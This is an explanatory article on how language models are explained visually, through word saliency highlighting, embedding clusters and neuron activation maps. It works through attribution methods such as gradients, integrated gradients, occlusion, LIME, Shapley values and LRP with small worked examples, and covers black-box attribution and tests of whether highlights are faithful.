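# Visual explanations of neural language models: word highlighting, embedding clusters and neuron activation maps

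## What the three views show and who they are for

A neural language model is a program that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and returns either more text or a label for the original text. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of internal numbers set by an automatic training procedure, so reading the program's code does not explain why the model gave one answer and not another. Developers and researchers often explain such models with pictures instead. Some colour each word of a text by how much it mattered to the output. Others group the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model uses to represent words and texts, or draw them as a map. A heatmap can show how strongly a neuron, one small unit of the network, responds to each word.

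In *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, a survey of published charts, Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022) name these three views together. They write that language models are hard to explain to third parties, and that visualization is "often the bridge that language model designers use to explain their work". A third party is anyone who did not build the model but has to understand it.

The survey covers papers, software and online posts, and sorts the charts by the part of the network they depict. Braşoveanu and Andonie say that such pictures help people understand a model quickly, but they did not test this with readers. They complain that a red-and-blue chart from SHAP, a popular library for scoring inputs, lacks a legend for its start and end values, so people must check the documentation. They also note that most visualizations seemed designed to show properties of neural networks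 that researchers already knew about.

### One sentence in three pictures

Suppose a model sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and labels "The service was not good" as negative with a probability of 0.92. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Word highlighting colours each word according to its saliency score, which measures how much the word mattered to the label. One simple way to calculate the score is to delete the word and see how far the probability of "negative" falls. Deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.10, so "not" scores 0.82 and gets the darkest colour. Deleting only "good" lowers it from 0.92 to 0.70, so "good" scores 0.22.

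The second picture shows the sentence among other reviews. The model represents each review as a vector, and an algorithm groups vectors that lie close together into clusters. The sentence might be grouped with "The food wasn't great" and "Not worth the price". The algorithm only groups the reviews, so a person looks at the cluster and names it "negated praise" based on their own interpretation.

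For the neuron picture, someone picks a single neuron and writes down its activation, the number it outputs, at each word.

| | The | service | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score for "negative" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Activation of one neuron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The two coloured rows look so similar that a reader could easily confuse them. The saliency row indicates that the label would probably flip if "not" were removed. The activation row shows that this neuron responds most strongly at "good", but not whether the label depends on the neuron.

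### From the words to the label

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents text-generating transformers as a running sum, in which each token starts with a vector and every part of the network adds to it.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Here each word is one token. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a row in a large table. The embedding for "good" is the same in every sentence, even when "not" comes before it.

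The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and its value at any layer is called the token's hidden state. Each layer changes the vector twice. One change comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens. For the token "good", the block computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. If "not" receives a weight of 0.6, much of what the block adds at "good" comes from "not". Information in this type of transformer flows only forward through the sentence, so the hidden state at "good" can contain information about the whole phrase, but the one at "not" contains nothing about "good".

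After attention comes the feed-forward or MLP block, where the neurons are. A neuron has a list of input weights and a list of output weights. Write h for the token's hidden state, k for the input weights and v for the output weights. The neuron's activation is

activation = g(h · k)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and g is a simple function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Take a hidden state at "good" of (1, 2, −1) and input weights of (0.5, 1, 0.5). The sum is 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.0, the figure in the table above. The neuron then adds its activation times v to the hidden state. With output weights of (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2) it adds (−0.2, 0.6, 0.4). A real layer has thousands of neurons, and the block adds all their contributions together.

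At the end, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a table with one column for each possible output. The table has a column for every token in the vocabulary if the model generates text, and two columns in the review classifier. The results are raw scores called logits, such as 1.5 for "negative" and −1.0 for "positive". The softmax function raises the constant e to each score and divides each result by their total, which turns these two logits into probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08.

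The three pictures use measurements from different points along this path. Coloured text relates the input tokens at one end to the score of one output at the other, and shows nothing in between. A cluster picture uses the hidden states at one layer, chosen by its maker. A neuron heatmap shows a single number per token from inside one MLP block. Heatmaps show neurons rather than entries of the hidden state because individual neurons are more likely to mean something on their own. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this is because g acts on each neuron separately.

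Attention weights are also easy to visualize, and a good part of Braşoveanu and Andonie's survey concerns them. People sometimes colour words by attention weight and present the result as importance. But the weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so a word with a large weight can still contribute little if its vector is very small.

Of the three views, only word highlighting uses the model's output in its calculation. A researcher can draw embedding clusters or a neuron heatmap without looking at the model's answer, and needs a further experiment, such as switching a neuron off, to learn whether the pattern affected the output. Information can be present in the hidden states without reaching the output. Belinkov and Glass (2018) give an example from machine translation in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. A classifier trained on a translation model's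 sentence vectors identified the tense about 90% of the time, but the model's translations had the right tense only 79% of the time.

### One decision or the model in general

Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) distinguish methods that help explain one particular decision from methods that describe what a model has learned in general in their report on a 2018 workshop, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. These are usually called local and global explanation.

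The coloured review is a local explanation. A score of 0.82 for "not" applies only to this sentence and this label, so it does not show that the model handles negation well. The model might still fail on "not only good but superb". A cluster map of ten thousand reviews is a global description and does not by itself explain why any one review got its label. Neuron heatmaps are harder to classify as local or global, because each one comes from a single text, but people usually collect the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly and draw a general conclusion about what it detects. The invented neuron above might respond to praise, to negated praise or to the ends of short sentences, and one heatmap is not enough to tell which.

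The choice between explaining single decisions and averaging over many can determine whether researchers see a pattern they can interpret. Alishahi and colleagues describe a study of a speech recognition model in which explanations of single decisions rarely produced such patterns. Averaging over all the sound frames that the model had transcribed as the same letter worked somewhat better.

### Faithful, plausible, or a help in predicting the model

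An explanation can be good in several ways that are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

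Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In a forward test, people see an input and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. For example, a reader of the coloured review might be asked to predict the model's output for "The service was good".

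Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the coloured words more convincing, trust the model more when they saw them, and so make better decisions, even though the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The colours could also help users predict that answer. Someone who sees that a review is negative and that the tool has coloured the full stop can infer that the model said "positive". For this sort of reason, Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples in their forward test separate from the examples on which people made predictions. They also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

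Conversely, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) found that word highlights that did well on faithfulness tests were not necessarily good indicators of whether a question-answering model had used the text supplied to it.

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the picture, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Sun warns that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Asking readers cannot replace these tests because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

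With any of these pictures, it helps to ask what its maker measured, whether the thing measured affected the model's output, and whether a person who did not build the model understands the picture correctly.

Researchers have neglected to evaluate how well these visual explanations work. Belinkov and Glass discussed all three kinds in 2018 and found that evaluation was difficult and "often limited to qualitative examples", meaning a few pictures that looked sensible. They cited three exceptions, including a study in which people compared two ways of grouping the words of an input and judged which was more accurate or which they trusted more.

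Studies with human participants were still rare in 2025, at least in explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human involvement, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss user studies that the abstract described in other words. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated with actual users. Many of the existing studies were weak, and some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

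### Who has to understand the picture

Third parties need explanations for different tasks. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts people by their role in relation to a system. Operators interact with it, executors make decisions that it informs, decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, and examiners audit it. One person can have two roles, such as a doctor who runs a diagnostic model and decides on the treatment.

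An everyday user mostly has to decide whether to rely on an answer. Seeing "good" in dark red and "not" in white in the coloured review might be enough to make the user suspicious. A domain expert has to compare the model's reasons with professional knowledge. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) lists a clear rationale and causal attribution among a doctor's needs, while a patient needs a simple, culturally accessible explanation, partly to give informed consent.

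Auditors and regulators have to check claims across many cases and hold someone to account for them. A single heatmap is of little use for this, because they need to know how it was computed and how often the pattern holds. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that the formality such outsiders require may conflict with the simplicity end users want, so one picture is unlikely to serve both.

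People affected by a decision need to be able to challenge it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that language models write about their own answers, argues that faithfulness alone is too narrow a test. According to the paper, an explanation should also help people take effective action, such as contesting an automated decision.

European law sets a minimum for this last group. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that people subject to such fully automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the result. A complex formula or a description of every computing step is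 not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. Of the three views, only word highlighting made by altering the input comes close to this, and even then a dark colour on a word does not show which replacement would have changed the result.

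## How importance scores for words are computed

Deleting words, as in the review example, is one way to calculate saliency scores, and other methods can give different scores for the same model and sentence. All of them treat the model as a function S that turns a text into a single number, such as the logit for "negative", and score each token by its effect on that number. The methods differ in how many times they have to run the model and in whether they need access to its internals or only its outputs.

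### Gradients

The gradient of S with respect to an input number is the rate at which S changes when that number changes slightly. Each entry of a token's embedding has its own gradient. A program computes the gradients for all the tokens by running the model forwards once and then working backwards once from the output to the input.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took this method from image recognition and were among the first to use it on text. They approximated S near the actual sentence with a linear function,

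S(e) ≈ w · e + b

where e is the embedding, w is the list of gradients and b is a constant. The absolute value of each gradient was the saliency score for that entry. For "I hate the movie", all three of their sentiment models gave high scores to "hate".

Colouring a word requires one number instead of a whole list, and there are two common ways to get it:

gradient norm = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

gradient × input = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

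Suppose "good" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 0.3). The gradient norm is √0.34, or about 0.58, and gradient × input is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The norm is never negative, so it measures how sensitive S is to the word but not in which direction. Gradient × input can be positive or negative, and it estimates how far S would fall if the embedding were replaced with zeros. For this reason, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes it as an implicit comparison with an all-zero input.

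This estimate uses the slope at a single point, so it can fail badly where S is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Li and colleagues found that one of their own pictures was misleading. They tested a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads word by word, on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Only the second clause had high saliency scores, but the network labelled the whole sentence very negative and the second clause on its own positive. It must have relied on the first clause despite the low scores there. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation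 for highly nonlinear models.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over many points instead of taking it at one. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, a neutral input, and moves in a straight line to the real input x in m small steps. It calculates the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

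score of entry i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over k = 1, …, m of ∂S/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding entries. With enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to S(x) − S(x′), the model's output for the real text minus its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and adding steps if it is off. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the difference, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

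The baseline determines what the scores explain. If S is 3.0 for the text and 0.2 for the baseline, the scores add up to 2.8. If S is 1.2 for the baseline, they add up to only 1.8, and each word's share may change too. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. For text, they use embeddings made entirely of zeros. No real word has such an embedding, but they argue that zeros can reasonably represent an unimportant word because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Others use the embedding of a mask or padding token.

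No baseline is right for every purpose. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes comparing the input with several baselines.

### Deleting words

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, is the method from the review example:

score of word i = S(text) − S(text without word i)

Scoring words by deleting them one at a time takes 501 model runs for a 500-word text, one on the full text and one for each deletion. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the shortened text may be ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data. Some versions replace each word with a mask token or another word instead of deleting it.

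LIME, a method from 2016, deletes many random combinations of words. It records each altered text as a list z, with 1 for every word that is still there and 0 for every word that is gone, and notes the model's score. It then fits a linear model to these records by choosing the constant b and the weights w that minimize

sum over altered texts of π(z) × (b + w · z − S)², plus a penalty that keeps the weights simple

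Here π(z) gives more weight to texts that are closer to the original. The fitted weights are the saliency scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIME by default uses thousands of altered texts regardless of input length, which takes a lot of computation with a large language model. The paper's variant uses about five or ten altered texts for each unit of text and deletes only a few units at a time.

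Shapley values come from the study of how to share costs or gains among people. Start with none of the words, add them one by one, and write down how much S changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

score of word i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [S(words before i, plus i) − S(words before i)]

Ten words can be added in 3,628,800 orders, but many orders share the same combinations of words, so computing the exact values takes only 1,024 runs of the model, one for each combination. Thirty words would take more than a billion runs. The SHAP library therefore approximates the values, for example by using a sample. Like LIME, SHAP runs the model on some combinations of words that are very different from normal text.

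### Two models small enough to work out by hand

Two toy models show how much the choice of method matters. Each has two possible input words, coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The baseline is a text with neither word.

In the "not good" model, S = not × good, so the score is 1 only if both words are present. Occlusion gives each word 1, because deleting either one lowers S from 1 to 0. The gradient for each word equals the value of the other, which is 1, and multiplying by the input leaves 1. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the gradient for each is α, which averages 0.5 over the path, so each word gets 0.5. The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. The first word added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each word gets 0.5.

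In the "superb, excellent" model, S = min(1, superb + excellent), so either word alone gives the full score. Deleting one leaves S at 1, so occlusion gives both words 0. The gradient is also 0, because the sum is 2 and S is flat above 1. With integrated gradients, the sum at the point α is 2α, so the gradient for each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which averages 0.5. For the Shapley value, the first word added raises S by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word again averages 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes this same function to show how both deletion and gradients can fail.

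| Method | "not", "good" | "superb", "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All of these numbers are correct, but the methods measure different things. Occlusion measures how S changes when one word is removed and the rest stay. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the difference in S between the text and the baseline among the words, so their scores add up to 1 in both models. Zeros for "superb" and "excellent" therefore do not mean that the model ignored the praise, and a score of 0.5 for "not" does not mean that deleting it would halve S. Deleting it would reduce S to zero.

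LIME can give either set of scores. If it weights all four combinations of words equally and uses no penalty, every word in both models gets a score of 0.5. If it counts only the full text and the texts with one word missing, its scores match those of occlusion.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of S = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. They say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

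A colour for each word also cannot show that words act together. Consider a third model, S = 0.5 × "fresh" + 0.5 × "tasty", in which each word contributes separately. All four methods give its words 0.5 each. With Shapley values, the pictures for all three models would look the same, although in one the words need each other, in another either can replace the other, and in the third they are independent. To tell the models apart, someone has to test the pair:

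S(both words) − S(only the first) − S(only the second) + S(neither)

This comes to 1 for "not good", −1 for "superb, excellent" and 0 for "fresh, tasty". Because each number describes a pair of words, showing it takes a line between the two words or a second picture, and a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

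### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score (the logit), called relevance, and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP's central principle as conservation, which means that the contributions in every layer should add up to the logit.

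The basic rule shares out relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. Suppose a neuron received 3 from one input and 1 from another, for a total of 4, and has a relevance of 2. The inputs then get 1.5 and 0.5. In general,

Rᵢ = sum over j of (wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)) × Rⱼ

where wⱼᵢxᵢ is the contribution of input i to neuron j, zⱼ is the total that neuron j received, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

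This rule does not work for every part of a transformer. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out additional ones:

- A function with a single input, such as the g in a neuron, passes its relevance back unchanged.
- Where an attention block multiplies a weight by a token's vector, AttnLRP gives half the relevance of the product to each, so words that only steered the attention also get some of it.
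- The softmax that produces the attention weights follows the rule Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣRⱼ), where xᵢ is an input to the softmax and sᵢ the corresponding output. Part of the relevance stays behind in a constant term, because a softmax returns positive numbers even when all its inputs are zero.
- Normalization, which rescales a hidden state, passes relevance back unchanged. A more direct linear approximation would leave nearly all of it in a constant term.

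Because of the constant terms, the word scores may not add up exactly to the logit. In the "not good" model, the rule for products gives each word a score of 0.5.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the AttnLRP calculation as the input times a modified gradient, which is why it takes only one backward pass. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already reported that the original LRP reduces to gradient × input when a network's activation functions consist of straight-line pieces.

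LRP scores can depend on a model's implementation as well as on the function it computes. For example, consider two networks that implement the "superb, excellent" model and give the same output for every input. The first adds up the two words and returns min(1, sum). When both words are present, the relevance of 1 passes back to the sum, because it is the function's only input, and each word gets 0.5. The second network calculates h = max(0, 1 − superb − excellent) and returns 1 − h. For the same input, h is 0, so the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance and both words get 0.

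Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with identical outputs should get identical scores, a property they call implementation invariance. They show that LRP and DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues' method) lack it. Integrated gradients has it, and so does SHAP, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Dependence on implementation might not matter to someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer, but it makes scores from different models harder to compare.

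Researchers are still changing the rules for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the MLP blocks. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions break conservation because they leave out positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that also needs one forward and one backward pass. The method starts with the vector the model uses to score the target token and carries it back through the layers. A token's score is the product of the resulting vector and the token's embedding. The user has to set weights for the different paths through each block, such as the paths through a neuron's two sets of input weights, so with this method too, the user's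 choices affect the colours.

| Method | Needs the model's internals? | Approximate cost for n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass, or 2 forward and 1 backward to save memory |
| Occlusion | No | n + 1 forward passes |
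| LIME | No | thousands of forward passes by default |
| Exact Shapley values | No | 2ⁿ forward passes |

### What to explain when a model writes text

A classifier has one output to explain, but a model that writes text chooses one token after another, and each choice has its own set of importance scores. With a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 50, the first answer token has 200 scores and the last has 249, because it also depends on the 49 answer tokens before it. Whoever makes the visualisation has to decide which part of the answer to explain and which number should represent that part before colouring any words.

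The simplest target is the logit of one token. Using the token's probability instead can give different scores, because softmax makes that probability depend on all the logits. A word in the prompt can make "are" more probable by lowering the logit of "is", without affecting the logit of "are".

Scoring input words by their effect on the difference between two logits shows why the model preferred one word to another. For example, the text "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". Suppose, with invented numbers, that gradient × input gives "keys" 1.2 and "cabinet" 0.9 for "are", but 0.2 and 1.1 for "is". Both nouns seem important from the scores for "are" alone. Subtracting the scores for "is" leaves 1.0 for "keys" and −0.2 for "cabinet", so "keys" favours the plural and "cabinet" slightly favours the singular. Because gradients are linear, this subtraction gives the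 same result as applying gradient × input to the logit difference directly.

For a whole answer, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log probability of its tokens,

S = (1/L) × sum over t = 1, …, L of log p(answer token t, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens)

where L is the length of the answer. The answer stays the same while the method alters the prompt, so S shows how likely the model would still be to write those exact words.

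*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes Sequence Salience, an early tool for exploring such targets, built for people who write prompts. The user clicks on any part of an answer, and the tool colours the text before it using either the gradient norm or gradient × input. The user can also type in an answer the model did not give and see which parts of the prompt would favour it.

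In one of their examples, a developer asks a model to recommend dishes based on a few sample recommendations in the prompt. The model suggests quiche to someone who cannot eat eggs. When the developer clicks on this recommendation, the tool gives the darkest colour to a line in a sample about onion soup: "It has cooked onions in it, which you don't like." The mistake is in the next line, which recommends the soup anyway, so the developer still has to read the text around the darkest line to find it.

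Colouring thousands of separate tokens would make a long prompt hard to read, so Sequence Salience can add up the token scores for each word, sentence, line or paragraph. Adding favours long passages. A sentence of 20 tokens scoring 0.05 each totals 1.0, while a sentence of three tokens scoring 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05 totals 0.9 and looks less important, even though it contains the token that matters most. Averaging would reverse the order, giving the long sentence 0.05 and the short one 0.3. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out, so +0.6 and −0.5 in one sentence add up to only 0.1. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that summing can make long segments look too important, but did not find this to be a major issue in the cases they tried.

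MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores larger units directly by deleting whole sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process. In a document of 20 sentences with 20 words each, deleting every word separately would take 400 runs. MExGen could delete the 20 sentences first and then split the top two into 40 words. Even if it scored the other 18 sentences again, it would need only 20 + 58 = 78 runs. The drawback is that words in sentences that scored low in the first round never get their own scores. If a document states the crucial fact twice, deleting one sentence at a time might miss both, as in the "superb, excellent" model.

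### Influence through the model's own text

Many models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Explaining the final sentence by adding up the direct scores of the prompt tokens misses the influence that passes through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method meant to recover that influence.

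CAGE first uses an ordinary scoring method to find how much each part of the answer depends on everything before it, including earlier parts of the answer. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their total, so the influences on each part add up to 1. Then it multiplies the influences along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products.

Take the prompt "Ann has 3 apples. She buys 2 more.", to which a model responds with "3 + 2 = 5" and then "Ann has 5 apples." Suppose the final sentence depends on the first prompt sentence by 0.05, on the second by 0.15 and on the calculation by 0.80. The calculation depends on the two prompt sentences by 0.6 and 0.4. (These numbers are also invented.)

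| | Direct influence | Through the calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann has 3 apples." | 0.05 | 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.53 |
| "She buys 2 more." | 0.15 | 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.47 |

The direct scores alone make the second sentence look three times as important as the first, although the sum needs both. For longer answers, a matrix formula adds up all the paths at once:

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here A is the table of normalized direct influences, I is the identity matrix and Y contains the total influences.

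Walker and Ewetz tried this on arithmetic problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. In the example they show, adding up the direct scores missed two of the sentences needed for the answer, while CAGE highlighted all the necessary sentences and none of the irrelevant ones. CAGE also did better than direct scores in most of their accuracy tests.

The calculation relies on simplifications. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Multiplying influences assumes that they pass through the text linearly, which a transformer does not guarantee. Walker and Ewetz say that the graph is an abstraction, not a direct description of the model's internal computation. The graph also covers only the text the model wrote. If the written steps did not lead to the answer, the graph's quality depends on whether the underlying scoring method gives those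 steps low scores.

### When only the outputs are available

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text. Users then cannot compute gradients or LRP, or use the formula for a whole answer, which needs probabilities. They can still use a method that deletes words, but it has to turn each new answer into a number.

MExGen removes parts of the text and measures how similar the model's new answer is to the original one. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model reads a short biography and answers that Beyoncé was born and raised in Houston. If the text keeps "Born and raised in Houston" and loses only what follows, the model repeats its answer and the similarity is 1.0. If the phrase is cut to "Born in Houston", the model answers that she was born in Houston, and the similarity is 0.4. If the whole passage about Houston is removed, the model replies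 that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity drops to 0.01.

The choice of similarity measure affects the scores. In one experiment on summaries, two measures that use embeddings to compare the meaning of answers ranked the parts of the input in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. Correlations between log probability and five text-based measures were only 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log probabilities when they are available.

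Text-only methods are useful to auditors because someone other than the developer can carry them out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a developer could conceal undesirable behaviour by choosing which alterations to test, and they suggest letting another party make that choice.

A further difficulty is that language models often generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If someone deletes a word and the answer changes, the deletion may not be the cause. Comparing one answer from before the deletion with one from after would therefore highlight some words by chance.

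Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, address this with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. The method collects many answers to the original prompt, replaces one word with a word that has a similar embedding, and collects many answers to the altered prompt. It converts each answer into an embedding, so that answers with the same meaning count as similar even if the wording differs. Then it compares the two groups using the energy distance,

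E = 2A − B − C

where A is the average distance between an original answer and an answer to the altered prompt, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the average distance among the others. Suppose that B is 0.20 and C is 0.22. If A is 0.21, then E is 0, and the swap changed the answers no more than chance did. If A is 0.45, then E is 0.48, which points to a real effect. The method repeats this for several similar words and averages the results. It also calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the swap had no effect.

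In one example, Rauba and colleagues highlighted the five most influential words in a description of a patient, but none had a statistically significant effect. Without the p-values, the highlighting would have suggested that these words mattered. The researchers conclude that the model was stable, although a high p-value can also mean that there were too few answers to detect an effect. Conversely, testing 100 words at the usual 5% threshold should produce about five false positives even if no word has any influence.

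Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models and found correlations between the rankings ranging from −0.07 to 0.44. They take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to different words, but noise would also lower the correlations. In a separate check, the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated when the researchers collected few answers and stabilized as they collected more.

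Large samples take a lot of computation. Testing 50 words with three replacements each and 20 answers per replacement requires 3,000 answers, plus those for the original prompt. Replacing a word also measures something different from deleting it. The nearest neighbour of "good" might be "great" or "bad", and the result will depend on which one the method picks. Rauba and colleagues list the difficulty of finding reliable neighbours as a limitation of the method.

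Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid most of this computation by training a second model. It learns from many prompts and responses which sentences tend to go together, partly by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones. A small network then uses this to pick out the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of a response, without running the original model again. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal, because the method highlights sentences that fit the response according to patterns in past text and doesn't test whether removing them would change the response.

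## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the output

Each scoring method measures something different about a model, so a dark highlight alone does not show that a word drove the output. The usual check is to change the darkly highlighted words and run the model again.

### Deleting the dark words, or everything else

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and a tester deletes the two words with the highest saliency scores. If the probability falls to 0.30, the comprehensiveness of the highlighting is

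0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

The tester can also keep those two words and delete all the others. If the probability is then 0.85, the sufficiency gap is

0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Good highlighting should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the probability of the model's original output falls a lot when the dark words are removed. It should also have a small sufficiency gap, meaning that the probability falls little when only those words are kept. Both measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020.

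Either number can be misleading when words act together, for example if the highlighting marks only one of them. In the "superb, excellent" model, deleting that word changes nothing and keeping it alone is enough, so comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap are both 0. In the "not good" model, deleting the word lowers the score from 1 to 0, and keeping it alone also gives a score of 0, so both measures are 1. Neither result means the highlighting marked the wrong word.

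The results also depend on how many words the tester deletes. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, therefore average over every possible number. They count changes of label instead of changes in probability, so a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts but a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 does not. They compared highlighting single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Because a pair of phrases covers more text than a single word, they deleted the same number of tokens for each kind of highlighting. They also included a random selection for comparison. Single words did best on comprehensiveness and pairs of phrases on sufficiency.

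A deletion test favours scoring methods that work by deletion. Occlusion, for example, gives its highest score to the word whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can beat it when the test deletes only one word. This result follows from how occlusion is defined and is not evidence that occlusion explains the model better.

Highlighting can also pass the test but still be incomplete. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the highest-scoring tokens with blank spaces in posts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Replacing the tokens that integrated gradients scored highest caused large drops in accuracy, but the method often marked only a few toxic keywords and missed words that mattered because of their context.

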